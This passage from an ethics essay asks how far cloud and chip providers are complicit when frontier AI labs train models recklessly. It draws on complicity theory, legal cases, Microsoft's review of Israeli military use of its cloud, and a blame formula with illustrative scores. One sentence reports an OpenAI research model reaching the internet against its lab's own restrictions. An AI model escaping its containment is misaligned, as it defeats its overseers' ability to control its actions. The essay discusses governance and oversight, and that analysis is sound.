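If the wrong is haste, whether the provider is complicit depends on the details of the plan. Suppose a provider promises a lab a bonus for releasing a model by June, and both know that the lab can meet that date only by cutting its safety tests short. Cutting them short is then part of the plan the two companies made, and the provider can't endorse the plan while disowning that part. If the lab had time to finish the tests but skipped them anyway, the haste wasn't part of the shared plan. Amazon didn't specify the commercial milestones in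 its announcement, so it's unclear from the announcement whether they reward speed.

Other wrongs lie outside the shared project. When a lab hides a failed safety test from its provider, it can't be carrying out a joint plan, because on Bratman's account nobody can share a plan that works by deceiving him. On Bazargan-Forward's account, participants can be responsible for more. The man who wanted a clean yard had to answer for the damage to the orchids, though he never wanted it. Likewise, an investor might have to answer for a lab's recklessness if it was a foreseeable way of pursuing the agreed goal, even if the investor would have preferred the lab to be careful.

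Requiring the provider to intend the recklessness is also odd, because the lab doesn't intend it either. A reckless lab wants a powerful model and goes ahead despite knowing that it may be dangerous, just as a reckless driver wants to get home quickly but doesn't want to hit anyone. If complicity required an intention to endanger people, the accomplice would have to meet a stricter condition than the principal. Bazargan-Forward mentions a view among legal scholars that avoids this problem, on which the state of mind an accomplice needs varies with the crime. On this view, a provider would have to intend to help with the training run and know about the danger, but wouldn't have to want the danger.

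### Purpose or knowledge

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a helper must want the crime to succeed or need only know about it. According to Kutz, American law mostly requires purpose, while knowledge is enough in Britain. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), the Second Circuit held that a man who sold counterfeit notes was not an accessory to their possession by the person his buyer resold them to, because he had no further interest in the notes once he was paid. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), by contrast, an English court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding and abetting an offence. Its weighbridge operator had told a driver that his lorry was overloaded, but still gave him a ticket and let him drive away.

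The main argument for requiring purpose is that almost anything can help a criminal. As Kutz points out, the law puts few limits on what counts as assistance, so it has to limit complicity mainly through the helper's state of mind. If knowledge were enough, an ordinary business might have to investigate its customers and turn many of them away.

The US Supreme Court recently gave this concern great weight in a copyright case. The internet provider Cox had received more than 163,000 notices about its users' infringement over two years. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), the court held unanimously that Cox's knowledge of the infringement was not enough to make it liable. Cox would be liable only if it had intended its service to be used for infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. A year earlier, the court rejected Mexico's claim that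 American gun manufacturers aided unlawful sales to drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the court as saying that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to "every unaffiliated retailer" it fails to make follow the law.

A hyperscaler could cite both decisions, since its chips have many lawful uses. But Cox served a mass of users, and the gun manufacturers sold through shops they didn't own. A provider that builds a data centre for one lab knows that customer well and may partly own it. Expecting the provider to pay attention to what the lab does would hardly stop ordinary commerce.

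An example from the judgment in *Gamble* helps show why knowledge can be enough for complicity. Lord Devlin, then a High Court judge, imagined a man who sells a gun for use in a murder. The seller may not care whether the victim lives or dies, and may be "interested only in the cash profit", but he can still be an aider. Morally, that seems right. Not caring whether a customer kills somebody is a serious fault, so it would be strange to treat it as an excuse. Purpose matters more to how much blame the seller deserves. A seller who hoped for the death would be worse than one who didn't care, for the reason Blomberg and Hindriks give about the two robbers.

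If knowledge is enough for some blame, a cloud company can't escape it by saying that it only wanted to be paid. But Devlin's seller knows both that his customer plans a murder and that murder is wrong. A provider may know exactly which model a lab is training and sincerely believe, as many well-informed people would, that there is nothing wrong with it.

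## What can a provider know and stop, and how does that affect its responsibility?

Lord Devlin's gun seller knows what his customer is planning, and once he has handed over the gun he can't take it back. A compute provider usually knows much less about what its customer is doing, which tends to reduce its responsibility. But it supplies the machines for weeks or months and can turn them off during that time, and this control tends to make it more responsible.

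### What a provider can see

Much of the research on what cloud companies can see began as advice to governments. In 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed borrowing a rule from banking. Before renting out very large amounts of computing power, a provider would have to verify who the customer was, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. American cloud companies had no such duty at the time.

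An identity check can expose a stranger who uses a false name, though a front company might still get past it. The check adds little when the customer is a frontier lab, since Amazon, for example, already knows who Anthropic is. It also does not show what a customer is training.

Compute accounting measures how much arithmetic the customer has bought. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert the bill into operations:

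operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

The hypothetical run on fifty thousand chips for ten weeks uses 84 million chip-hours, which the provider can convert into about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations without reading the lab's code. The least certain number is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, assumed here to be 40%. If the provider knew only that this share was between 20% and 60%, its estimate would range from 0.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

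A provider also can't count operations that run on other companies' machines. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If three providers each supplied a third of the hypothetical run, each would count about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below that threshold. Egan and Heim therefore thought providers would have to cooperate to prevent evasion. Splitting a single run between distant buildings is difficult, but a lab could do different stages of training on different clouds.

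Workload classification means inferring what kind of work the chips are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that billing records and basic hardware data would probably be enough to distinguish a frontier training run from other work. Training keeps thousands of chips working in step, day and night, whereas customers' questions come in waves and a small group of chips can answer each one. But a lab could try to disguise its training, and the paper listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish, because a model spends much of that stage generating answers, just as it would for customers.

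A provider cannot use any of these methods to learn what data the lab is using or whether it has run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues thought nobody could verify this without access to the customer's code and data. They hoped that *confidential computing*, which protects data even while a computer is working on it, might eventually let labs prove facts about a training run without revealing their secrets.

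Governments have done less with these proposals than the researchers hoped. Biden's order directed cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American labs and have providers check compliance as well as keep records. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any of that happened. Providers therefore learn about American frontier labs mainly by doing business with them. A company that builds a data centre for one lab knows who is using it, how many chips it contains and roughly what they are for.

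### The run, the danger and the wrong

How much a provider has to know depends on the theory of complicity. Lepora and Goodin set a fairly low minimum:

- The contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- The contributor knows that she is contributing, or her ignorance of it is culpable.
- She knows that the other person's act is wrong, or her ignorance of that is culpable.

Ignorance is culpable, roughly, when someone could and should have known better. Lepora and Goodin don't require a contributor to share the wrongdoer's purpose to be complicit. In one of their examples, a woman gives Sam a match, knowing he will use it to kill a man. She may want only to give Sam a match, but because she knows what it is for, she can't keep her intention wholly separate from Sam's.

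A compute provider might not know that a training run is happening, that it is dangerous, or that it is wrong. The first is the hardest to believe, especially if the provider designs chips with the lab or prepares a site for it. A provider may not know whether a lab is using its chips to train a model or answer questions at a given time, but it can't credibly claim not to know that the lab trains frontier models.

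The danger is much harder for a provider to see, because it depends partly on test results that the lab keeps private. Sometimes the lab doesn't know about the danger either, as when OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September 2026. Any cloud company supplying the machines could hardly have been expected to know more about OpenAI's restrictions than OpenAI did. A provider that logged network traffic might have noticed an unusual connection, but not that OpenAI had ruled out such connections in its safety argument.

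Providers know that training frontier models may be dangerous in general, since the labs warn about it. But just as a driver may trust others to stop at a red light, a provider may rely on a lab to behave properly until the provider has reason to think that that lab or a particular training run is unusually dangerous.

A provider with shares in the lab may find reason for concern sooner, since investing has given some cloud companies access to sensitive technical information. But a large company can receive a warning without acting on it, because the engineer who hears about a failed test may have no say over the contract. If companies can know things, it seems fair to expect them to pass warnings to someone who can act on them.

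A provider may not realize that it is contributing to a wrong because it lacks a fact, such as that the lab skipped a safety test, or because it makes a moral mistake. For example, it might know exactly how dangerous the lab thinks its model is but wrongly believe that the benefits justify the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether sincere moral mistakes excuse people. Lepora and Goodin think it depends on whether the ignorance is culpable.

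Well-informed people disagree about whether it is wrong to build frontier models, so even if it is, it would be harsh to say that every provider should have known. But a company that stands to earn $110 billion by deciding that it isn't wrong has reason to distrust its confidence in that judgment. Disagreement is also a poor excuse for a provider that has doubts. If its directors think there is a one-in-five chance that the lab is doing something terrible, supplying it is more like taking a known risk than acting in ignorance.

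The lesser wrongs are easier to recognise as wrong. Hardly anyone thinks a lab may hide a failed safety test or ignore a report that its agents have hacked somebody, so a provider that knows the lab has done such a thing can't plead moral uncertainty. Ignorance is therefore a better defence against the charge of helping a lab gamble with everyone's lives than against the charge of helping it break a promise.

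### What Microsoft found in its own records

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its relationship with Israel's Ministry of Defense, with help from an outside firm, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The ministry bought software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used the company's cloud and AI technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

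On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Human Rights Watch (2025) identifies it as Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, and describes vast quantities of calls intercepted every day in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days after the *Guardian* report, Microsoft opened a new review and hired a law firm to conduct it. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's services, including specific cloud storage and AI services.

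Microsoft did this without opening the customer's files. According to Smith, the reviewers used the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. The evidence, which included how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report. Microsoft's record-keeping resembles what Heim and colleagues had proposed the year before, except that no government had ordered it.

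A provider that says it can't look at a customer's data may still be able to learn a good deal from its own records. Microsoft found no breach in May, but by September, after journalists had told it what to look for, it had found evidence of one in its records. Smith didn't give dates for those records, so they may not all have existed in May. He thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources knew things that Microsoft couldn't find out without breaking its privacy commitments.

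The case undermines the claim that cloud companies have no say in how customers use their services. Nobody suggests that Microsoft told the unit whose calls to record, but it decided which of the unit's uses could continue, and it could switch off the others while continuing to protect Israel from cyberattacks. It had made more detailed decisions after the attacks of 7 October 2023, when it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages and, by its own account, approved some requests and refused others. A provider that can veto a use is responsible for what it knowingly allows to continue, even if it doesn't direct the customer's work.

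The comparison with frontier labs is limited. A storage bill might help confirm *The Guardian*'s allegation, which concerned a huge archive of phone calls, but a bill for chips wouldn't show that a lab had cut a safety test short. Microsoft's standard terms also prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the company didn't have to decide for itself whether the surveillance was wrong. Its withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished parts of *The Guardian*'s report, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had responded to a request for comment.

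### Choosing not to know

Microsoft's ignorance was partly its own choice, because it had promised not to read customers' files. There was nothing shameful in that promise. Banks don't look inside customers' safe-deposit boxes, and people would stop using the boxes if banks did. Frontier labs have an even stronger reason to want secrecy, because a cloud company that inspected their training data would often be a rival.

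Other kinds of chosen ignorance are worse. Suppose a lab offers to send its provider a free monthly summary of its safety tests, with the trade secrets removed. The provider refuses on its lawyers' advice, so that nobody can later claim it knew about a problem. It has avoided the information because it might have had to act on it, not to protect confidentiality.

A provider that refuses summaries of a lab's tests seems slightly less blameworthy than one that reads about a failed test and carries on, because it might have acted better if it had known. But it deliberately made sure that nobody would find out whether it would have. If it refused the summaries because it already suspected bad news, the difference in blame seems very small.

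Providers and labs also negotiate confidentiality. A provider may be unable to inspect a dangerous run in its sixth week because of a contract it signed two years earlier. When it signed, it could have asked the lab to report any serious failure of containment, or to let an independent auditor confirm that certain tests had taken place. A lab desperate for chips might well have agreed. If the provider never asked, it is partly responsible for its own ignorance, at least if providers should be judging their customers at all.

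A duty of confidentiality also doesn't prevent a company from reading the letters it receives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. EFF reported that neither company gave a substantive reply and that Amazon didn't acknowledge the request. They may have investigated in private, but a company that has received a detailed letter can no longer say that nobody had raised the matter.

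### A contribution that continues

Egan and Heim point out that once an exporter has shipped a chip, nobody can take it back or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud company can restrict or end a customer's access at any stage. They were writing about export controls, but this difference also affects when a supplier's knowledge counts.

A gun dealer who learns of a murder plot the day after selling the gun should call the police. If he doesn't, he has done something wrong, but he still didn't know about the plot when he sold the gun. A provider, by contrast, keeps contributing throughout the training run. Suppose it learns at the end of the sixth week that a ten-week run is seriously dangerous. If it does nothing, it will supply the last four weeks of computing power, or 33.6 million chip-hours, knowing of the danger.

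A provider might reply that in those last four weeks it only fails to prevent a wrong. That would help its case, because most people think it is worse to help a wrongdoer than to fail to stop one. Suppose someone lends a man a car, then hears that he is on his way to commit a murder and doesn't try to get it back. The lender fails to prevent the murder, but a chauffeur who hears of the same plan and keeps driving is helping to commit it. Because a provider has to work constantly to keep a data centre running, it looks more like the chauffeur.

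Even if the data centre ran itself, so that the provider did nothing after the warning, the provider would be less like the lender than like a driverless taxi company whose dispatcher learns that a passenger is on his way to commit a murder. The car would keep going without her, but she could stop it from her desk. Few people would think of her as a mere bystander, because her company owns the car and is charging by the mile to take him there. Similarly, a provider that owns the chips and charges by the hour has a stronger duty to intervene than a passer-by would, even if staying connected isn't strictly a new act.

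How soon a provider should intervene depends on how good the warning is. An anonymous rumour wouldn't justify shutting down a customer's work, and a company that reacted to every rumour would be an unreliable supplier. Providers need time to investigate. Microsoft made its announcement 50 days after *The Guardian*'s article. If a provider took that long to investigate a 70-day training run, it would have 20 days left to intervene if the warning came on the first day. If the warning came at the end of the sixth week, training would finish before the investigation did.

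Continuing to supply a lab during an honest, urgent inquiry is less bad than continuing after the inquiry has confirmed the danger. But if the possible harm is catastrophic, the provider should act before it has proof, for example by asking the lab to pause the run while they both investigate. A pause would cost money, but the lab could save its progress and resume later.

Ending the service stops a provider's contribution from growing, which has some value, but it doesn't undo what the provider has already contributed. A partly trained model is a set of files, and a lab can go on training it if it finds enough chips elsewhere. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a SpaceX filing about a contract with another customer for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Under that contract, the customer keeps ownership of its content, AI models and data.

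### What the contracts allow

Microsoft's general terms give it a broad basis for objecting to what customers do. They require human oversight and access controls for AI, and they prohibit customers from using its cloud and AI services to inflict harm on people or organisations. Taken literally, the prohibition on harm would rule out much ordinary military work. Yet it might not cover a reckless training run that hurt nobody, because it refers to harm rather than danger.

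Usage rules also achieve little unless somebody checks whether customers follow them. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Yet an AI company can examine its customers' requests more easily than a cloud company can examine a training run.

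The known terms of Anthropic's supply contracts mostly concern when Anthropic can cancel. According to Sean, it can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft is in breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. These terms protect the providers' income, but they don't show whether Amazon or Microsoft could suspend the service because of what Anthropic was training.

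Even without such a right, a provider could turn off the machines and face a claim for damages. When a provider says that a contract prevents it from stopping, it may mean only that stopping would be expensive. Amazon's minimum payments average about $11 billion a year, so the cost could be enormous, which may make a provider's decision to carry on more understandable.

SpaceX can leave its agreements with Anthropic more easily, though not quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how the terms changed. Under those SpaceX published in June 2026, either company could give 90 days' notice to end the deal after the first three months, or from about August. By October the companies had expanded the deal from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. They had also reduced SpaceX's freedom to leave by postponing the earliest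 date for giving notice to January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

A ninety-day notice period is longer than the hypothetical ten-week run, so a provider that gave notice on the first day would still be supplying the lab when the run ended, unless another term allowed it to act sooner. Notice periods like this give both companies time to rearrange their business, but are of little use in an emergency.

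SpaceX has suggested that ending its deal with Anthropic would cost it little. In June it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could use the capacity for its own models or easily rent it to another customer, because frontier computing power was so scarce. The deal has since become much more important to the company. Bloomberg reported in October that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. But if SpaceX was right about the shortage, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford to stop supplying a dangerous project.

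### Musk's condition

When the deal became public in May 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, attached what sounded like a moral condition. In posts on X quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior people at Anthropic to understand how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He added that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps, but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

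It isn't clear that this right exists. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition wasn't in the formal press release. Musk may have been describing an unpublished clause, the ordinary right to give notice, or only what he would like to do. Later that month he gave a commercial reason for wanting a short lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. If SpaceX did take the chips back, an outsider might struggle to tell whether it did so to protect humanity or to train Grok.

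The posts are therefore weaker evidence of providers' control over their customers than Microsoft's withdrawal is. Microsoft switched something off, while Musk only announced that SpaceX could. Even if his condition were binding, it would let SpaceX judge the results of Anthropic's work but not direct that work. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harming humanity, and saw that as a new risk to Anthropic's supply of computing power.

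But the posts do affect how SpaceX can defend itself. A supplier that announces it has looked into a customer's safety practices can't easily claim later that those practices were none of its business, and it is more answerable for what it learned. If the inquiry was careful and honest and the answers were reassuring, SpaceX also has a better excuse than a provider that never asked, because it would have had some reason to think that Anthropic was behaving responsibly.

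Another weakness of Musk's wording is that it would let SpaceX act only after an AI has done something that harms humanity, which may be far too late in a catastrophe. Preventing one would require a provider to be able to suspend a training run within days of a credible warning, before anyone is hurt.

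## How does Lepora and Goodin's scale of complicity rate a compute provider?

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin judge how much blame an accomplice deserves by combining what she contributed, knew and wanted. According to Hugo Slim's review of the book, it began with a talk that Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, gave in a war-torn country. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and wondered whether her answer made her complicit. She and Goodin, a philosopher, concluded that complicity comes in degrees and is sometimes the best option in a bad situation. Their scale therefore measures pro tanto blame, the blame an act attracts in one respect, before weighing what might justify it.

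Joseph Reagle has applied the framework to technology in *Digital complicity* (2018), though not to training compute. He notes that Facebook's executives were preoccupied with growth and didn't intend to build a platform for Russian propaganda. He argues that this doesn't necessarily clear them, but he finds such cases hard to assess because even a dire harm can depend on uncertain events. A compute provider is hard to assess for the same reason.

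### Ten ways to be involved

Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from ideas often confused with it. The definitions in the table follow *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. The examples of compute providers are new and assume that the lab is doing something reckless.

| Variety | What the agent does | What a compute provider might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full joint wrongdoing | Shares the plan and performs the same acts | Trains the model side by side with the lab |
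| Co-operation | Shares the plan but performs a different part of the wrong | Runs one stage of the reckless training itself |
| Conspiracy | Helps to form the wrongful plan | Agrees a schedule that leaves no time for safety tests |
| Collusion | Plans the wrong in secret | Secretly arranges with the lab to hide a failed test |
| Collaboration | Goes along with a wrongful plan that others made | Prepares machines for a schedule it knows is reckless |
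| Complicity simpliciter | Knowingly contributes in some other way | Rents out machines while knowing about the recklessness |
| Connivance | Tacitly assents | Hears about a failed test and says nothing |
| Condoning | Forgives the wrong | Publicly excuses a reckless release |
| Consorting | Keeps close company with the wrongdoer | Goes on appearing at the lab's events |
| Contiguity | Is physically close to the wrong | Owns the building next door |

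The first four make someone a co-principal, because her own acts are part of the wrong. Collaboration and complicity simpliciter (plain complicity) are ways of contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. The last four are only associations, and may have no effect on the wrong.

A company that knowingly rents machines to a reckless lab, and does nothing more, best fits complicity simpliciter. Lepora and Goodin compare contributing to giving money to a Boy Scout at the door, which helps the troop's project without making the donor a member. Similarly, the United States could lend Britain ships for its war with Germany without fighting alongside it. They think Kutz's talk of "doing one's part" blurs the difference between helping from outside and joining in.

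Whether a provider is also a collaborator depends on the lab's plan. If the lab plans to build a model that nobody should build, a provider that knows this and prepares a data centre to suit the plan is collaborating. If the lab instead plans an acceptable run and decides halfway through to skip a test, a provider that finds out and keeps the machines running knowingly contributes to a reckless run. But it isn't collaborating in the recklessness, because it fitted its work around the original plan, not the decision to skip the test.

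Joint design is harder to classify. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. It treats them as co-operating co-principals, not as accomplices. Amazon's chip designers also adapt their products for a particular customer, so by analogy Amazon might seem to be a co-principal in whatever Anthropic does wrong.

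There are two reasons to resist that conclusion. First, the consultants know that their customer wants the database for tracking the innocent, whereas a Trainium chip can train a cautious lab's model as easily as a reckless lab's. Second, the example itself is debatable, because the book's test is whether the act is part of the wrong, and installing a database looks more like equipping the regime to track people than like tracking them. A chip designer would more clearly meet that test if its engineers helped to run the reckless training.

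A company can have different roles in different wrongs. Someone who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. The same would be true of a provider that helped a lab plan a reckless schedule and then withdrew before training began, leaving the lab to carry out the plan on other machines.

Mere association becomes complicity when it encourages the wrongdoer. Suppose a provider's managers hear that a lab has hidden a failed test and say nothing. The lab, having learned that nobody will object, hides another. The managers' silence contributed to the second concealment, though not to the first. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review of Gregory Mellema's book of that name, makes a similar point about people who cover up a crime. They can't contribute to the crime, which is already over, but they may contribute to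 a further wrong, such as the criminal's escape from justice. Publicly excusing a reckless release therefore doesn't make a cloud company complicit in that release, but it may make the company complicit in the next one.

### Four factors

Once someone counts as complicit, Lepora and Goodin make her blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes this as an equation:

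blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is responsibility, B is the badness of the wrong, C is the contribution and S is the shared purpose. Responsibility multiplies both terms of the equation, so an agent who has none isn't to blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame for it. An agent who shares none of the robbers' purposes can still be to blame, because the first term doesn't contain S.

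The responsibility factor depends on how far agents meet the minimum conditions for complicity, which concern whether they act voluntarily and what they know. Cloud companies normally choose their customers freely, so their responsibility depends mostly on what they know or should have found out. If a provider couldn't have discovered the danger, its score is zero however many chips it supplied.

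The badness of a wrong is separate from how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. In one of the book's examples, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Pulling the trigger is worse than making the threat, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. An accomplice's blame therefore doesn't depend on how much blame the principal deserves. A provider that fully understood a danger could be more to blame than a lab whose engineers had a good excuse for misjudging it.

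Two identical contributions can also deserve different amounts of blame, because badness is a factor. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells the same essential bomb component to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops it on thousands of civilians. The second sale is worse, other things being equal. Lepora and Goodin judge acts by what someone could have expected at the time, so they must mean that the scientist could have foreseen the difference. A hyperscaler that rents the same chips on the same terms to a careful lab and a careless one could be blameless for the first contract but complicit through the second.

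Contribution has the most inputs. One is centrality, the share of the likely ways of committing the wrong that depend on the contribution. Another is proximity, which Lepora and Goodin use to mean an act's place in the chain of events, not physical distance. A contribution counts for less if many choices and chance events still have to follow before the wrong occurs. Providers supply machines during the training itself, so they are close to a wrongful training run but further from a wrongful release.

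Reversibility matters because an act that nobody can undo may lock in the steps that follow. Selling chips is harder to reverse than renting them. Timing matters too, since an accomplice can contribute before or during a particular act, or after it if the wrong is part of a continuing practice.

The remaining inputs concern the plan. A plan-maker helps to form it, and a plan-taker only follows it. If one scientist helps to plan a nuclear bomb and another does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay, Lepora and Goodin call both complicit, although their roles are very different. They also ask how responsive an accomplice is. Someone who merely accepts a plan does only what it stipulates, even if she can see that it won't work. Someone who adopts the plan watches what the others are doing and adjusts. A provider that delivers the agreed number of megawatts can be a plan-taker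 who merely accepts the plan, whereas engineers who talk to the lab almost daily about its next chip are much more responsive.

Shared purpose depends on how far the accomplice's purposes overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them, and how much they guide what she does. An overlapping purpose may not guide her actions at all. For example, an executive might sincerely hope that a lab's model will cure diseases, but sign the contract only because it pays well.

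The same fact can count toward more than one of these inputs. Close work on a lab's next chip makes a company more responsive, which increases its contribution, and is also evidence that it shares the lab's purposes. Lepora and Goodin could correctly reply that a company can be responsive without sharing those purposes, because people sometimes help to plan a project for reasons quite different from their partners'. But anyone who fills in the formula still has to be careful not to raise both numbers because of a single fact.

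### Scores for three suppliers

Suppose a lab does something seriously wrong in training a model, with a badness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three companies supply the lab. The first rents it machines and wants only to be paid. The second sells it chips outright. The third rents it machines, owns part of it and designs chips with its engineers. *Big AI* (van der Vlist et al., 2024) describes how deeply AI now depends on the infrastructure and investments of the large technology companies, so the third company's mix of roles is realistic. The numbers below are illustrative guesses and don't describe any actual company.

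| Supplier | R | C | S | Blame if B = 0.8 | Blame if B = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rents out machines | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| Sells chips outright | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.016 |
| Rents, invests and designs | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.702 | 0.324 |

The renter gets a middling value for responsibility because it knows that the lab trains frontier models, but not what its safety tests found. The seller knows even less about what happens after delivery. Its contribution is a little larger because it can't take the chips back, although it is further removed from the training run. The investor has better information, shapes the machines to suit the lab and wants the model to succeed. Its score at the higher level of badness comes from:

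(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.432 + 0.27 = 0.702

If every factor has a maximum of 1, the highest possible score is 2, so a score of 0.702 doesn't mean that the investor is 70% to blame. The scores for different agents also aren't shares of a fixed amount of blame.

The difference between the renter's and seller's scores is too small to mean anything. If the renter's responsibility were 0.54 instead of 0.5, its score would be about 0.13, above the seller's. The investor's lead is less sensitive to such errors. Even if we had overestimated the investor's responsibility, contribution and shared purpose by 0.2 each, and underestimated the renter's responsibility and contribution by the same amount, the investor would still score higher, at 0.294 against 0.28, as long as the renter still shared none of the lab's purposes.

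However, we didn't need the formula to put the investor at the top, because the investor has the highest value for every factor that varies, and raising a factor never lowers the score. The formula could add something only when one party is higher on one factor and lower on another. The seller contributes more than the renter but is less responsible, so which of them is worse depends on the exact size of both differences, which nobody knows how to measure to one decimal place.

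The book's abstract calls the formula a "decision heuristic", which seems the right use for it. It can help a company see which facts matter and how they interact. For example, a score can change during a contract, so a judgment made at signing would miss later changes. If the renter learns in the sixth week that the run is dangerous and carries on, its responsibility might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. With everything else unchanged, its score for the remaining supply would rise from 0.12 to 0.216.

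### Blame that ignores the size of the wrong

The last column of the table shows a problem. When badness falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the renter's score falls to an eighth of what it was, as expected, but the investor's falls only by about half, because the second part of the equation, R × S, doesn't include badness.

This can produce absurd rankings. A friend who helps with minor shoplifting and fully shares the thief's purpose (R = 1, B = 0.05, C = 0.5, S = 1) scores 1.025. An arms dealer who knowingly equips a massacre and cares only about the money (R = 1, B = 1, C = 0.9, S = 0) scores 0.9, though hardly anyone would think the friend is more to blame.

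One repair is to multiply shared purpose by badness as well:

blame = R × B × (C + S)

The shoplifter's friend now scores 0.075 and the arms dealer still scores 0.9. The investor scores 0.648 if the lab's wrong is serious and 0.081 if it is minor. Lepora and Goodin might prefer to keep the equation and assign a small S to sharing a trivial wrongful purpose, but S depends on the purpose's overlap, strength and influence, and a person can be fully committed to a purpose as trivial as stealing a chocolate bar.

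The choice matters for AI because people disagree so much about how bad the labs' conduct is. On the original equation, an investor would get a substantial score even from someone who thinks the lab has done almost nothing wrong. If badness were zero, the investor would still score 0.27, which can't be blame for complicity because there would be no wrong to be complicit in. The equation also gives a score to someone who shares a wrongful purpose but contributes nothing, though Lepora and Goodin don't regard such a person as complicit.

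The investor's 0.3 for shared purpose is also doubtful. Lepora and Goodin are concerned with accomplices who share *wrongful* purposes. If the wrong is recklessness, there may be no wrongful purpose to share, because even a reckless lab doesn't aim at danger. With S at zero, the investor scores 0.432 on either version of the equation, which is still 3.6 times the renter's score. All of that difference comes from what the investor knows and contributes.

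### Aid agencies in the Rwandan camps

Lepora and Goodin developed their own organisational example in *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) and returned to it in the book. In 1994, a genocide in Rwanda killed between 500,000 and one million people in about 100 days. More than two million people fled, many of them to camps in neighbouring countries. Leaders of the defeated Rwandan army (FAR), which had taken part in the genocide, gained control of the camps. They diverted aid, trained recruits, killed opponents and used the refugees as human shields.

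The aid agencies had to choose between staying, which would strengthen the perpetrators of the genocide, and leaving, which would mean abandoning people in desperate need, including the victims of a cholera epidemic at Goma in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo).

Lepora and Goodin take the principal wrong to be the abuse of civilians as shields, not the genocide. They classify the FAR's leaders as co-principals who made the plan. Radio journalists who spread the FAR's propaganda co-operated, and leaders of the self-proclaimed government in exile colluded. Zaire's government was a collaborator, because it let the FAR bring in heavy weapons and helped it trade for more, but did not itself use the refugees as shields.

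Some individual aid workers seemed to connive. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people." Lepora and Goodin think connivance is too weak a word for what the agencies themselves did, since they knew what was happening and provided material support. But the agencies weren't collaborators either, because they never adopted or willingly complied with the plan to abuse civilians. They were guilty of complicity simpliciter, as is a company that rents machines to a lab it knows is reckless.

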